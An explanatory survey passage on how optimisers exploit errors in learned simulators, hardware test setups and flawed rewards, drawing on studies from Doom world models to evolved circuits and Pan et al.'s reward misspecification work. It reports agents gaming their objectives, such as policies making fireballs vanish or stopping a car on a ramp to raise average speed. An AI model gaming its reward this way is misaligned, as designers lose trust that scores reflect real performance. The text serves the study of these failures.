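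### A version of Doom without fireballs

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) made an early comparison of this kind using a scenario from the video game Doom. Monsters across the room throw fireballs that the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The scenario counts as solved when the average score over 100 games is more than 750.

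Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of Doom in which the player moved at random, and used the recordings to train two neural networks. One compressed each frame into 64 numbers. The other predicted the next 64 numbers from the current ones, the player's action and the network's memory of earlier steps. It also predicted whether the player would die. This second network could then simulate the game by using each prediction as the input for the next step.

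The policy, called the controller, had only 1,088 parameters, compared with nearly 1.7 million in the predicting network. An evolutionary algorithm tuned them to make the controller survive as long as possible in the learned game.

The learned game reproduced much of Doom. Walls stopped the player, and several fireballs could cross the room at once, although the number of monsters was not always right. But in early experiments the controller found two tricks that do not work in Doom itself. One way of moving kept the monsters from ever firing in some games, and when a fireball did begin to form, the controller could move to make the fireball disappear.

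At each step, the controller received the predicting network's memory as well as the 64 numbers. The memory is useful in normal play because it contains information about what is likely to happen next. In a car-racing game, adding it raised the average score from 632 to 906. In the learned Doom, however, the memory also determined what happened next, so the controller could in effect read the game engine's internal variables, which an ordinary player cannot do. It could not change them directly, but every action affected the next memory update. The search could therefore favour actions that led to memory states from which no fireball followed.

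Ha and Schmidhuber made such exploits harder to find by adding randomness. The network assigns probabilities to different outcomes, such as a monster firing or holding back, and the program draws one of them. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At a temperature of 1, the program follows the network's probabilities. A lower temperature favours the likeliest outcome, and a higher one makes unlikely outcomes more common. They trained the controller at five temperatures and ran each result in the original game 100 times:

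| Temperature | Imagined score | Score in Doom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random player | not given | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers scored almost the maximum in the learned game. Those scores were more than ten times their scores in Doom, where they did about as badly as a player moving at random. At a temperature of 1.15, the learned game was harder than Doom, and the controller scored higher in Doom than in the learned game. Its Doom score also beat the top score of 820 on a public leaderboard. Too much randomness made learning difficult, and at 1.30 the controller scored only just above 750 in Doom.

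Exploitation explains only part of the gap. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so almost any controller would have scored near the maximum and the search did not select for dodging. The disappearing fireballs, by contrast, depended on how the controller moved. Running the random player in the learned game would help to separate errors that benefit any controller from errors that the search found, but the table does not include that score.

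The imagined scores were also a poor guide to choosing the temperature, since the highest came at 0.10, which produced the worst controller. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best setting only because they had the original game to test on.

### Penalties for disagreement

A higher temperature makes the whole learned game noisier, including the parts the network predicts well. A more selective remedy is to train several networks on the same data, each from a different random starting point. The networks in this ensemble tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree where data are scarce, so disagreement is a rough warning that a prediction may be wrong.

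The training algorithm can then subtract the disagreement from the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, gives the general form:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s, u measures uncertainty, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 2, for example, an action with a reward of 1 is worth 0.8 if u is 0.1, but −0.4 if u is 0.7. The method MOPO uses such a penalty. MOReL, a related method, builds a pessimistic simulator that discourages the policy from leaving familiar states.

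An ensemble cannot reveal an error that all its members share. If the recordings never show a robot falling, every network may predict that the robot stays upright.

The penalty also discourages actions that are good but unfamiliar. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, illustrate this with a problem that resembles a choice between two slot machines. One machine pays out half the time, and the recorded data contain only plays of that machine. The networks' predictions differ from each other about ten times as much for the other machine. With a large enough penalty, a policy never tries the unknown machine, however good it is. Without the penalty, the policy tried it briefly and then settled on whichever machine was better. It did slightly worse than the penalized policy when the unknown machine was worse,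 but clearly better when that machine was better.

### How far ahead to imagine

Many researchers also keep imagined runs short and start them from recorded states, which gives prediction errors less time to build up.

*Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a method that plans a short way ahead in a learned simulator, acts, and then plans again at the next step. On a task in which a two-part pendulum must swing itself upright, the predicted and actual total rewards differed little across three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper tentatively attributes this to the short horizon and constant replanning. The result covers only one task, but it shows that optimising against a learned simulator doesn't always produce a large gap between predicted and actual reward.

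A short simulated run omits distant rewards, so many training algorithms use another neural network to estimate all reward after the last imagined step, and add that estimate to the run's total. With a discount factor of 0.99, the estimate counts for 95% of its full value after five steps and 37% after 100. Search can favour errors in this estimate, as it does errors in the simulator.

Ni and colleagues found that once they removed the disagreement penalty, short imagined runs failed because the estimates of later reward were far too high. Runs of 64 to 512 steps worked much better. They still used disagreement to decide when to end a run, before its predictions became unreliable. Across 33 datasets, their method performed about as well as leading methods that use penalties or similar caution, and it set new records on seven. It did best on recordings of poor behaviour and on some recordings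 of mediocre behaviour, where a cautious policy has little good behaviour to stay close to.

### Retraining the simulator as the policy changes

*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, notes that a fixed simulator fails most often in the new states that a changed policy visits. Researchers can record what the changed policy does and retrain the simulator on those recordings. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed repeating these steps for tasks more complicated than the ones they tested.

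Several recent projects use the loop to train robot arms inside video generators. Their policies turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *WMPO* (2025) points out that the large collection of robot recordings it uses consists mostly of successes. A simulator trained on these recordings predicts failures poorly until the researchers retrain it on the policy's own attempts.

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a learned simulator predicts a successful grasp but the real attempt fails. Rewarding the imagined grasp during training would reinforce a movement that does not work. The WoVR system trains a first simulator on 1,500 recorded attempts, improves the policy inside it, and then retrains the simulator on 1,000 attempts by the improved policy. It also starts some imagined runs near critical moments, especially points where the current policy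 has failed. This leaves fewer steps for errors to build up before the decisive contact.

Jiang and colleagues tested the system on four groups of ten tasks in LIBERO and gave each method 2,500 attempts per group. The starting policy, which had learned from very few demonstrations, succeeded 40.5% of the time on average. Reinforcement learning directly in LIBERO raised this to 44.6%, *WMPO*'s method to 50.9% and the new system to 69.5%. The relative difference was largest on the group of long tasks, where *WMPO*'s method stayed at the starting rate of 13.8% and the new system reached 35.8%. Prediction errors have more time to build up in long tasks, so this result fits the explanation that the new system controls them better.

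The comparison does not test that explanation alone, because the two systems also use different video generators, with about 5 billion parameters in the newer one and about 1.3 billion in the older. LIBERO is also a hand-written simulator with its own errors. The comparison reports success rates in LIBERO but not imagined success rates, so it shows that training worked but does not measure the gap between the two.

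*HaWMPO* (2026) adds another safeguard, a separate network that estimates how reliable each imagined run is, so that training can give unreliable runs less weight. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on LIBERO. It notes that the hand-designed signals used to train this network may not capture every kind of error. A search would still favour any errors that raise reward and that the network fails to detect.

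In Doom, randomness in the simulator made its errors harder to rely on. *WoVR+* (2026), a successor to the system of Jiang and colleagues, reports that too much randomness in the robot's actions instead makes false predictions worse. Random actions disrupt the robot's smooth movement, which probably takes the simulator further from its training data.

People could also correct a simulator without recording any new attempts. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes showing people pairs of simulated runs and asking which is more realistic. If asked instead which run performs the task better, they might prefer one that reaches the goal by passing through a wall, and training on that answer would reinforce the exploit.

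Their method mostly selects situations in which the members of an ensemble disagree, and asks for answers about those. In mazes of 10 by 10 cells, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6% to 97.2%. Choosing the situations evenly raised it to 93.2%. A program that knew the true rules supplied the answers, so the experiment did not test how well people would do. It also measured only the simulator's accuracy, not the behaviour of policies trained in it. The simulator still predicted nearly 3% of moves wrongly, and a search could exploit even a single false opening in a wall.

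### A robot that almost never fell in imagination

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, November 2026) reports much more detailed measurements. It examines the Robotic World Model, a published learned simulator of the four-legged robot ANYmal D. The simulator describes the robot with 45 numbers, such as joint angles and body speed, and predicts them 50 times a second. Policies train on simulated runs of 100 steps, or two seconds.

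Singh, an independent researcher, rebuilt the network and checked that its outputs exactly matched those of the released code. The developers had published one recording, which contains 200 seconds of simulated walking and no falls. Singh trained new simulators on this recording, trained policies inside them, and tested the policies in a hand-built MuJoCo model of the robot.

In each of three rebuilt simulators, at most one of 512 imagined episodes (0.2%) ended in a fall, but the same policies fell in all 80 of their MuJoCo episodes. Their imagined rewards were 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79. A policy trained in the developers' released model had a lower imagined reward, 2.07, but fell in only 10% of MuJoCo episodes.

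The lack of falls in the recording partly explains this. When Singh gave the rebuilt simulators the true history just before a real fall, they predicted the fall in at most 12% of cases. But the released model also missed all eight falls of its own policy in this test, and that policy still walked most of the time, so failing to predict falls was not enough to ruin a policy.

The failed policies also moved far outside the recorded behaviour. Their imagined states and joint commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the developers' own policy, compared with 1.9 times for the policy trained in the released model. One would expect this pattern if search had favoured errors that raised the score. But as in the low-temperature Doom simulator, some of the gap would have affected any policy, because the simulators rarely predicted a fall.

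These results do not test the published system at full strength, because the rebuilt simulators learned from about 8,000 recorded steps, compared with the 6 million that the developers report, and the three that missed the falls had no disagreement penalty. The MuJoCo model also only approximates the robot, and Singh calibrated it on the same recording. The developers' policy fell in 1 of 80 episodes in this model, which suggests that the model is reasonable for ordinary walking. The audit covered one trotting gait on flat ground and did not use a physical robot.

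### A penalty that made walking unprofitable

The developers' newer version of the simulator uses an ensemble of five output layers, or heads, on one shared network, and subtracts the heads' disagreement from the reward. Singh measured how well this disagreement tracked prediction error in the released model. It ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 after 100 steps, where 1 means a perfect match in order.

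But the disagreement was much too small. A correctly scaled estimate would cover about 68% of outcomes, and this one covered 4.6% after 100 steps. To reach 68%, it would have to be 6.6 times as large after one step and 31 times as large after 100. A single value of λ cannot correct both, because a penalty scaled correctly for the first step would be about a fifth of the right size at the hundredth.

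Part of the cause is that the program averages the five heads' predictions at each step and has every head continue from that average. Letting each head continue from its own predictions raised the coverage from 4.6% to 33%. The heads also share most of their parameters, which limits how much they can disagree.

A penalty can also be too strong. Singh trained a five-headed simulator from scratch on 6 million steps of data from the MuJoCo model, then trained a policy inside it. Over 2,000 updates, the imagined episodes shrank from 228 steps to one. The penalty outweighed the reward for walking, so each further step lowered the total reward and shorter episodes scored higher.

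Ending the episode immediately was therefore a good solution to the objective as written, so this was partly an objective exploit that the remedy introduced. Ending it that quickly probably also required a simulator error, because a robot that starts on its feet cannot fall over in a fiftieth of a second.

Singh admits two design mistakes in this simulator. It scaled the robot's measurements differently from the developers' version, so training gave too little weight to properties such as body tilt. Training also lasted only about a tenth of one pass through the data. A better-built simulator might not have had the problem, but the case still shows that a penalty setting may not carry over from one simulator to another. When the developers' policy walked, the heads disagreed by an average of 0.46 in the released model and by 1.08 to 2.04 in the simulators trained from scratch.

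### Better predictions, worse policies

Developers often check a learned simulator by having it predict one step ahead from recorded data, but this can be misleading about long runs. Singh compared simulators trained to predict only from recorded states with simulators trained to continue from their own predictions. Those trained only on recorded states had 10% less error after one step but five times as much after 368 steps. Their training had never included their own errors, and small errors grew over time.

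Accuracy over longer runs did not guarantee a usable simulator either. One version trained on the 6 million MuJoCo steps predicted new MuJoCo data better than the released model did at several distances. Singh then ran the developers' policy inside both:

| Simulator | Error after 1 step | 8 steps | 100 steps | 368 steps | Imagined falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 0.122 | 0.149 | 0.354 | 0.718 | 0% |
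| Trained on MuJoCo data | 0.087 | 0.124 | 0.280 | 1.616 | 39% |

The simulator that predicted more accurately up to 100 steps made a good policy fall in 39% of episodes. Such errors lower the score of good behaviour, so they can steer a search away from walking even when it finds no exploit.

In a final experiment, Singh briefly retrained copies of the released model on data from the same MuJoCo model that served as the test. All 18 copies tested predicted MuJoCo data better than the original did, both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced policies that failed. At the original learning rate, 20 small training updates were enough to cause failure.

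A copy failed if most of its policies scored below 0.15 for following the commanded speed and direction. The developers' policy scored 0.942, two policies trained in the unmodified released model scored about 0.6, and a robot that stood still scored 0.069. Singh introduced this measure after an earlier one ranked two simulators third and fourth out of nine because the policies trained in them never fell, although those policies only stood still.

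Singh chose the amounts of retraining to find the point at which policies stopped walking, and all the copies came from the same model, so the figure of 13 out of 18 can't be read as an estimate of how often retraining does harm. Only two copies were more accurate than the original after 100 steps, the length of the imagined runs in training, so most were better only over fewer steps.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why better predictions may not lead to better policies. The paper calls a simulator exploitable if it ranks at least one pair of policies in the opposite order from reality, and proves that these reversals are almost unavoidable when the range of possible policies is large. A reversal can be tiny, so the result does not show how much harm to expect. But retraining a simulator can lower its average error and still cause it to rank a policy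 that falls over higher than one that walks.

The 13 failures may have another cause. Disagreement between the heads rose in every copy except those that received only five updates on walking data, so the penalty may have made walking less rewarding. Singh mentions but did not test this possibility. The failures are therefore good evidence that short-range accuracy is a poor guide to a simulator's usefulness, but weaker evidence of model exploitation.

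Short-range error would have been a poor way to choose a simulator. The three copies with the lowest error after one step all failed, as did the three with the lowest error after eight steps. Running the developers' policy inside each simulator was a much better check. Two measurements from these runs, how well the policy followed its commands and how much the heads disagreed, each had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the quality of the policies trained in that simulator. This check requires a policy that already works, and it may only measure how far each copy had moved from the original.

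The main statistical tests Singh specified in advance did not settle whether any other check predicts walking. Each simulator's result rests on only two or three policies. After the short training the laptop allowed, even the policies from the unmodified released model fell in about a third of episodes. No independent group has yet repeated the audit.

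## Tests on physical hardware and real robots

Singh's audit compared one simulator with another. Testing on hardware is a firmer check because it doesn't rely on simulated physics, which could be wrong. A few researchers have run the entire search on a physical device, so every score is a real measurement. Many more search in a simulator and then test the winning controller on a robot.

### A circuit that evolved on a real chip

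In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that could tell two tones apart. Each candidate ran on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can change. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the chip's cells and encoded each candidate as a string of 1,800 bits.

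The output was supposed to stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other, where the tones were square waves of about 1 and 10 kHz. The circuit had no clock to make telling them apart easy. One cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long as a signal takes to pass through a cell.

Thompson scored each circuit by playing it five half-second bursts of each tone and comparing the average output voltages. Each generation had 50 circuits, and 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. The best circuit had no visible faults from about generation 4,100 onward.

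Thompson then held the outputs of more and more cells constant, for as long as the circuit still worked. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet holding one of them constant made the circuit much worse. He suggests they affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

Chip designers treat the cells as logic gates that are either on or off, but the search did not require the circuit to use them that way. A simulator that modelled ideal gates joined only by wires would have left out the effects this circuit relied on, so the circuit would probably have failed in it.

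The circuit did what Thompson wanted on a real chip, so it counts as a legitimate surprise. However, it depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. The chip's case was within about 5 degrees of 31 °C during the run, and the finished circuit worked perfectly across that range. Thompson cooled the chip to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows and heated it to 43 °C with a light bulb. At both temperatures, the output for one of the tones was at the wrong voltage a small fraction of the time.

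He also suspected that the circuit would fail on another chip of the same type, because delays and capacitances vary slightly between chips. He didn't try a second chip in this study, but he loaded the final population into a different region of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new region, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

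To remedy this, Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit would need to work under all these conditions to score highly. Domain randomisation uses the same idea, but with altered simulators instead of real chips.

### An oscillator that was really a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), by Bird and Layzell, describes a search for a circuit that oscillates 25,000 times a second. Such circuits usually rely on a capacitor for timing, but Layzell wanted to do without one. He used ten transistors on a board of programmable switches, which let the evolutionary algorithm connect them in any combination.

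Randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate, so a score based on oscillation alone gave the search nothing to build on. Layzell therefore also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was only noise. For an average frequency f above 60 Hz, the score was:

score = a + k (f_min / f_max)(f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here *a* is the strength of the output, *k* is a constant, and *f_min* and *f_max* are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings. The ratio *f_min* / *f_max* rewards a steady frequency, and the last bracket is largest when the circuit hits the target. At 60 Hz or below, the circuit's score was only *a*.

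Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed a weak signal whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell conclude that these circuits were probably amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory. Scoring used 20 readings spanning only 2 milliseconds, and the radio signals were steady enough over that time to earn a good score.

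The circuits used the board's printed tracks as an aerial. The tracks led to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, which made the circuits very sensitive. In many circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close to the board.

Since the radio waves and the amplification were real, the fault was in the score, which did not require the circuit to generate the signal itself. Layzell had set the 60 Hz limit so that the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply would not count as oscillation, but the limit did not exclude other signals in the room.

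Other circuits depended on equipment that was not meant to be part of the experiment. Some of Layzell's earlier circuits stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope, because they had been using it as a ground connection. Some of the working oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again once Layzell reloaded them, whether the iron was on or off, but only if he set the switches in the original order. He suspected that only that order produced some initial condition they needed, such as an electric charge.

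### Errors in the measurement

Measuring instruments can also introduce loopholes. In Thompson's experiment, the device that added up the output voltage gave slightly different readings for the two tones, even when a circuit only copied its input to its output. These useless circuits earned a small score, so the search could not improve on them. Thompson corrected the readings with two constants that differ by about 0.7%, which reduced the score of a plain copy to zero.

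Sampling a signal too slowly creates a similar problem, called aliasing. A 900 Hz signal measured 1,000 times a second looks like a 100 Hz signal. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) reports that circuits evolved on FPGAs exploited this to meet their frequency target while actually oscillating at a multiple of it. Their frequencies also changed with the temperature and the piece of silicon used. Layzell avoided aliasing by using a hardware converter that turned frequency directly into a voltage.

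A hardware search eliminates errors in simulated physics but can still exploit peculiarities of the place and equipment in which it runs. Researchers use the laboratory as a kind of model of the conditions in which a device will later operate. A circuit that depends on a particular soldering iron resembles a simulated swimmer that depends on a particular integrator, except that the circuit physically works, though only in one room.

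### Jakobi's experiments with noise

In the mid-1990s, Nick Jakobi and his University of Sussex colleagues Husbands and Harvey tested how much random noise a simulator should contain. *Noise and The Reality Gap* describes their experiments with the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across. The researchers measured how the robot's sensors and motors behaved, and built a simulator from equations fitted to those measurements.

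One task was to move quickly around a small arena without hitting obstacles, and the other was to drive towards a lamp. For each task, the evolutionary search ran five times with no noise, five times with noise matched to the real robot, and five times with twice that amount. Each run made 1,000 evaluations of two 20-second trials each. A run would have taken about 11 hours on the robot but took 40 minutes to an hour in simulation.

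The researchers then ran the evolved controllers on the robot. They gave each one a mark out of ten for how well it behaved in simulation, and another for how closely its behaviour on the robot matched the simulation. The averages were:

| Noise in the simulator | Obstacles: behaviour | Obstacles: match | Lamp: behaviour | Lamp: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Matched to the robot | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
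| Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Matched noise gave the best average in all four columns, but each average covers only five controllers, and the individual marks overlap. The match scores ranged from 4 to 8 without noise and from 6 to 10 with matched noise. The researchers also assigned the marks by their own judgement. The experiment is therefore reasonable but not strong evidence that matched noise is best.

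In a simulation without noise, one controller learned to turn through exactly 90 degrees every time, so it could circle the arena forever without hitting anything. The real robot never turned by exactly the same angle twice, so it drifted off its path. It then ran into objects because the controller ignored the sensors on one side.

Too much noise caused a different failure. One controller drove towards the lamp using a light sensor on each side of the robot. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors were only just lit, so their readings were too low to drive the wheels forwards. In the simulator, the doubled noise occasionally raised both readings enough to drive the robot forwards. The real robot had too little noise for this, so it jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall. The controller's match score was 2, the lowest of all 30 controllers.

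### What noise prevents and what it costs

Noise lowers the average score of a behaviour that works only when everything goes exactly right. Suppose an exploit earns 10 points when the robot performs it precisely and nothing otherwise, while an ordinary behaviour reliably earns 6. Without noise, the exploit works every time, so the search selects it. If noise spoils half the attempts, the exploit averages 5 points and the search selects the ordinary behaviour instead.

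Errors also accumulate when a behaviour depends on many precise movements. If each turn has a random error of about 2 degrees and the robot does not correct itself, its heading will typically be off by about 10 degrees after 25 turns. The robot that turned by exactly 90 degrees would have scored badly in a simulator with errors like these, and the search would have been more likely to produce a controller that used the sensors on both sides.

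Noise does little to prevent exploits that do not need precision. Sims's swimmers gained energy from fast twitching in general, so slight noise in their joint movements would probably not have stopped them.

Noise also penalises good behaviours that need precision, and it makes scores less reliable. If the random variation in a score doubles, the search needs four times as many trials to estimate the average equally well. Jakobi and colleagues used only two trials per evaluation, and they report that under double noise the same controller could get very different scores in two evaluations. More trials would have made the scores more reliable, but each run would have taken longer.

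Simulated noise must also reproduce the correlations between real sensors. Simulators often give each sensor independent noise, but Meeden (1998), in *Bridging The Gap Between Robot Simulations And Reality*, found that some groups of real sensors are highly correlated. Averaging eight sensors with independent noise reduces the noise by a factor of about 2.8, but if all eight err together, averaging does not reduce it at all. A search in a simulator with only independent noise could therefore favour controllers that average their sensors far more than it should. Meeden's model combined independent and shared noise, and controllers evolved with it transferred better to reality.

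### Randomising the whole simulator

The noise in Jakobi's simulator changed from moment to moment. Domain randomisation usually keeps properties such as mass and friction fixed during each trial but changes them between trials, so a policy cannot rely on one exact value of friction.

He and colleagues point out that randomisation is of limited use when the right action depends strongly on the properties being varied. For example, a block pushed across a table slides a distance of v²/(2μg), where v is its starting speed, μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravity. A push that moves the block 20 cm at a friction of 0.3 moves it 30 cm at 0.2 and 15 cm at 0.4. No single push is right for all three tables, so training on all of them would produce a compromise unless the policy could see where the block stopped and push again.

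### Searching for behaviour that transfers

The transferability approach, developed by Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux, keeps the simulator as it is but makes the search avoid behaviours that the simulator gets wrong. Their 2013 paper *Crossing the Reality Gap* describes this as making the optimisation algorithm aware of the limits of the simulation.

The researchers first run a few controllers on the robot and measure how much each one's behaviour differs from the simulation. They then fit a statistical model that predicts this difference for controllers the robot has not tried. The search looks for controllers that both score well in simulation and have a small predicted difference. Suppose one gait covers 100 cm in simulation but the model predicts a poor match, and another covers 80 cm with a good match. An ordinary search would keep only the first, but this method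 would also keep the second.

Mouret and colleagues studied the approach with a simple four-legged robot. They tested settings from across the whole range of its controller, both in simulation and on the robot, to compare the scores. Such broad testing would be impractical for a controller with thousands of parameters, but the method itself needs only a few physical trials.

Later projects used the same idea on other robots. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire* (2013) combined it with a search for many walking gaits, which saved time because one run could produce a whole collection. In *Optimization of Humanoid Walking Controller*, Oliveira, Doncieux and colleagues applied it to DARwIn-OP, a small humanoid robot. They treated the predicted quality of transfer as one objective, alongside measures of how well the robot walked in simulation.

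Unlike added noise, the transferability approach does not require engineers to know what is wrong with the simulator. A controller that exploits an unknown contact error behaves differently on the robot, and the measured difference counts against similar controllers.

The prediction can be wrong because it comes from only a few trials. A search could therefore favour a controller whose transfer the model overestimates, much as policies can exploit a learned simulator where its disagreement penalty is too small. Testing the winning controllers on the robot and updating the model would catch many of these mistakes. The approach can also reject a gait that works very well on the robot if the simulator underestimates it, because any mismatch counts against the gait.

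### Correcting the simulator with real data

Engineers can also use physical trials to correct the simulator. In a 2026 study, He and colleagues did this for collisions, where small errors in simulated friction or impact can send an object in the wrong direction. They used a robot arm to strike a block and recorded its motion with 16 cameras.

They first simulated 100,000 collisions in MuJoCo and trained a small neural network to predict the results. The network took the friction and damping values as inputs, so they could adjust those values until its predictions fitted the real collisions. They then made a few small changes to the network to account for effects that MuJoCo did not model. About ten real collisions were enough for both steps. The corrected network then replaced MuJoCo's calculation whenever the two objects collided.

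The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a policy that hits a block repeatedly until the block reaches a target. Policies trained in the corrected simulator succeeded about twice as often on the real robot as those trained in the ordinary one. Searches with many collisions also took 42 to 48% less time, because the network was faster than the original calculation.

Ten collisions is a small amount of data, but each pair of shapes needs its own network, so a robot that handles hundreds of household objects would need a lot more preparation. The researchers also assumed that properties such as friction stayed constant while they collected the data.

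A better success rate on the robot doesn't show that the earlier policies were exploiting MuJoCo, because the correction would help even if they weren't. A policy can miss its target simply because the simulator has the wrong friction value, even if the search didn't favour policies that exploited that error.

### When the simulator rules out the better behaviour

Some simulator errors prevent a search from finding a good solution. In *Real-IKEA*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied robots that open drawers. Many simulators simplify an object's shape to compute collisions faster, often by filling in hollows and holes. A drawer handle then becomes solid, so a robot cannot put a finger through it.

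Xu and colleagues built more accurate collision shapes for 83 IKEA handles and knobs, and combined them with cabinets to make 1,079 simulated objects. A policy trained with reinforcement learning on simplified shapes learned to pinch the handle and pull, while one trained on the more accurate shapes learned to hook a finger through the handle before pulling.

Pinching depends on friction, so it fails when a drawer is stiff. In a separate test, a scripted robot that pulled knobs this way always opened a smooth drawer, but succeeded only 10% of the time at normal resistance and never at high resistance. People controlling the robot remotely did much better, and with handles fixed at both ends, they opened the drawer every time, even at high resistance.

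The policy that learned to pinch had found the best method that the simplified simulator allowed, and was not exploiting anything. Pinching also works on a real drawer that slides easily, so an engineer who tested the policy only on such drawers would see it transfer successfully and might never learn that the simulator had ruled out a better method.

Xu and colleagues call their result "definitive proof" that accurate physics is the basis of robust manipulation. That claim is too strong, because they compared the two kinds of shape in simulation. Showing how much more reliable hooking is in practice would require trials with real drawers.

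### Controllers that worked on real machines

Many controllers trained in simulation do work on real machines. Jakobi and colleagues gave one of their lamp-seeking controllers ten out of ten because they could see no difference between its behavior on the real robot and in simulation. The result was notable at the time because the roboticist Rodney Brooks had warned that programs which worked well on simulated robots were nearly certain to fail completely on real ones.

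Training in simulation has since become standard for legged robots. The developers of ANYmal, the four-legged robot in Singh's audit, had earlier trained walking policies in a hand-written simulator and run them on the real robot. They measured how its motors responded to commands and trained a neural network to reproduce that response in the simulator. This removed a major source of error, because the delays and forces of real motors are hard to describe with simple equations.

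OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a block, and later to manipulate a Rubik's Cube, using domain randomisation, which varied properties such as friction, mass and the appearance of objects in the simulator. In 2023, researchers at the University of Zurich reported that Swift, a racing drone trained in simulation, had won races against three human champions. They had used recordings of real flights to correct the simulator's errors in motion and perception.

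These tasks are demanding, especially drone racing, which leaves little room for error. The results show that a controller can be optimised over a very large number of simulated trials without coming to depend on the simulator's mistakes. Dharna and colleagues' collection is mostly about surprising and unwanted behaviour, but it also lists plasma control in fusion reactors and the navigation of atmospheric balloons among the successes of reinforcement learning.

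Xu and colleagues write that simulation has been effective for locomotion and navigation, but that robust behaviour is still hard to obtain in tasks that involve a lot of contact with objects. This fits the kinds of error described earlier. A walking robot mostly touches the ground with its feet, whereas a hand that opens drawers touches many shapes and materials, and the details of each contact affect the result.

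### Are exploits rare, or did engineers remove them?

The successful robot projects above are weak evidence that simulator exploits are rare in serious engineering. In each project, the engineers took steps that would also make exploits less likely, such as measuring the motors, randomising the simulator or correcting it with recordings. We therefore can't tell much from these successes about what the search would have done without those steps. As in digital evolution, researchers also tend to leave earlier failed attempts out of their published accounts.

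Jakobi's experiment is more informative because it includes runs without noise. Even in those runs, the average match scores were 6.2 and 5.6 out of ten, and the researchers say they never saw a controller behave completely differently on the robot than in simulation. This is evidence that exploits do not inevitably dominate a search. However, the simulator was based on careful measurements of a simple robot, and each search made only 1,000 evaluations.

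Other early attempts went less well. Jakobi and colleagues describe a project in which Stefano Nolfi, Orazio Miglino and Domenico Parisi also evolved controllers for a simulated Khepera. The behaviour transferred badly to the physical robot at first, but a few more generations of evolution on that robot produced reliable controllers.

A controller can also transfer poorly without having exploited the simulator, because sensor delays and wrong friction values can spoil even a controller that no search has optimised. Running a hand-written controller and an optimised one in both the simulator and the robot could separate the two effects. If both controllers lost the same share of their score on the robot, ordinary inaccuracy would be enough to explain the drop. If the optimised controller lost much more, the search had probably favoured behaviour that gained from the simulator's errors. None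 of the transfer experiments described here made this comparison.

The evidence best fits the view that exploits are a common enough risk for engineers to plan against, and that in many robot tasks engineers can make that risk manageable. They can measure the machine that the simulator is supposed to represent, and they can run the finished controller on it before relying on it. For example, Valsalam, Hiller and colleagues evolved controllers that were meant to tolerate differences between simulation and reality, and built a physical four-legged robot to test whether the controllers did.

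## Whether stronger search exploits more

Engineers have kept exploits manageable in many robot projects, but only with the search methods available at the time. The direct test of whether a stronger search would exploit more is to keep the simulator and objective fixed and vary only the search. OpenAI's hide-and-seek runs came close to this, since agents trained with smaller batches never reached box surfing. Most other comparisons come from games, traffic models and programs that grade code, where the flaw is usually in the scoring rather than the physics.

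### Nine flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied such exploits systematically in four simulated settings: highway traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game *Riverraid*. They wrote nine flawed rewards for these settings and paired each with a "true" reward that represented what the designer wanted. They then trained agents on the flawed rewards and measured how they scored on both.

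Their main measure of strength was the size of the agent's neural networks, which they increased by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, abruptly in four of them. In one traffic task, the true aim was mainly to keep journeys short, but the flawed reward was average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge a car onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones learned to stop the car on the ramp, which kept the average speed higher even though the people in that car never arrived. For example, if merging slows ten cars to 25 metres per second, their average speed is 25, whereas nine cars at 30 and one at a standstill average 27.

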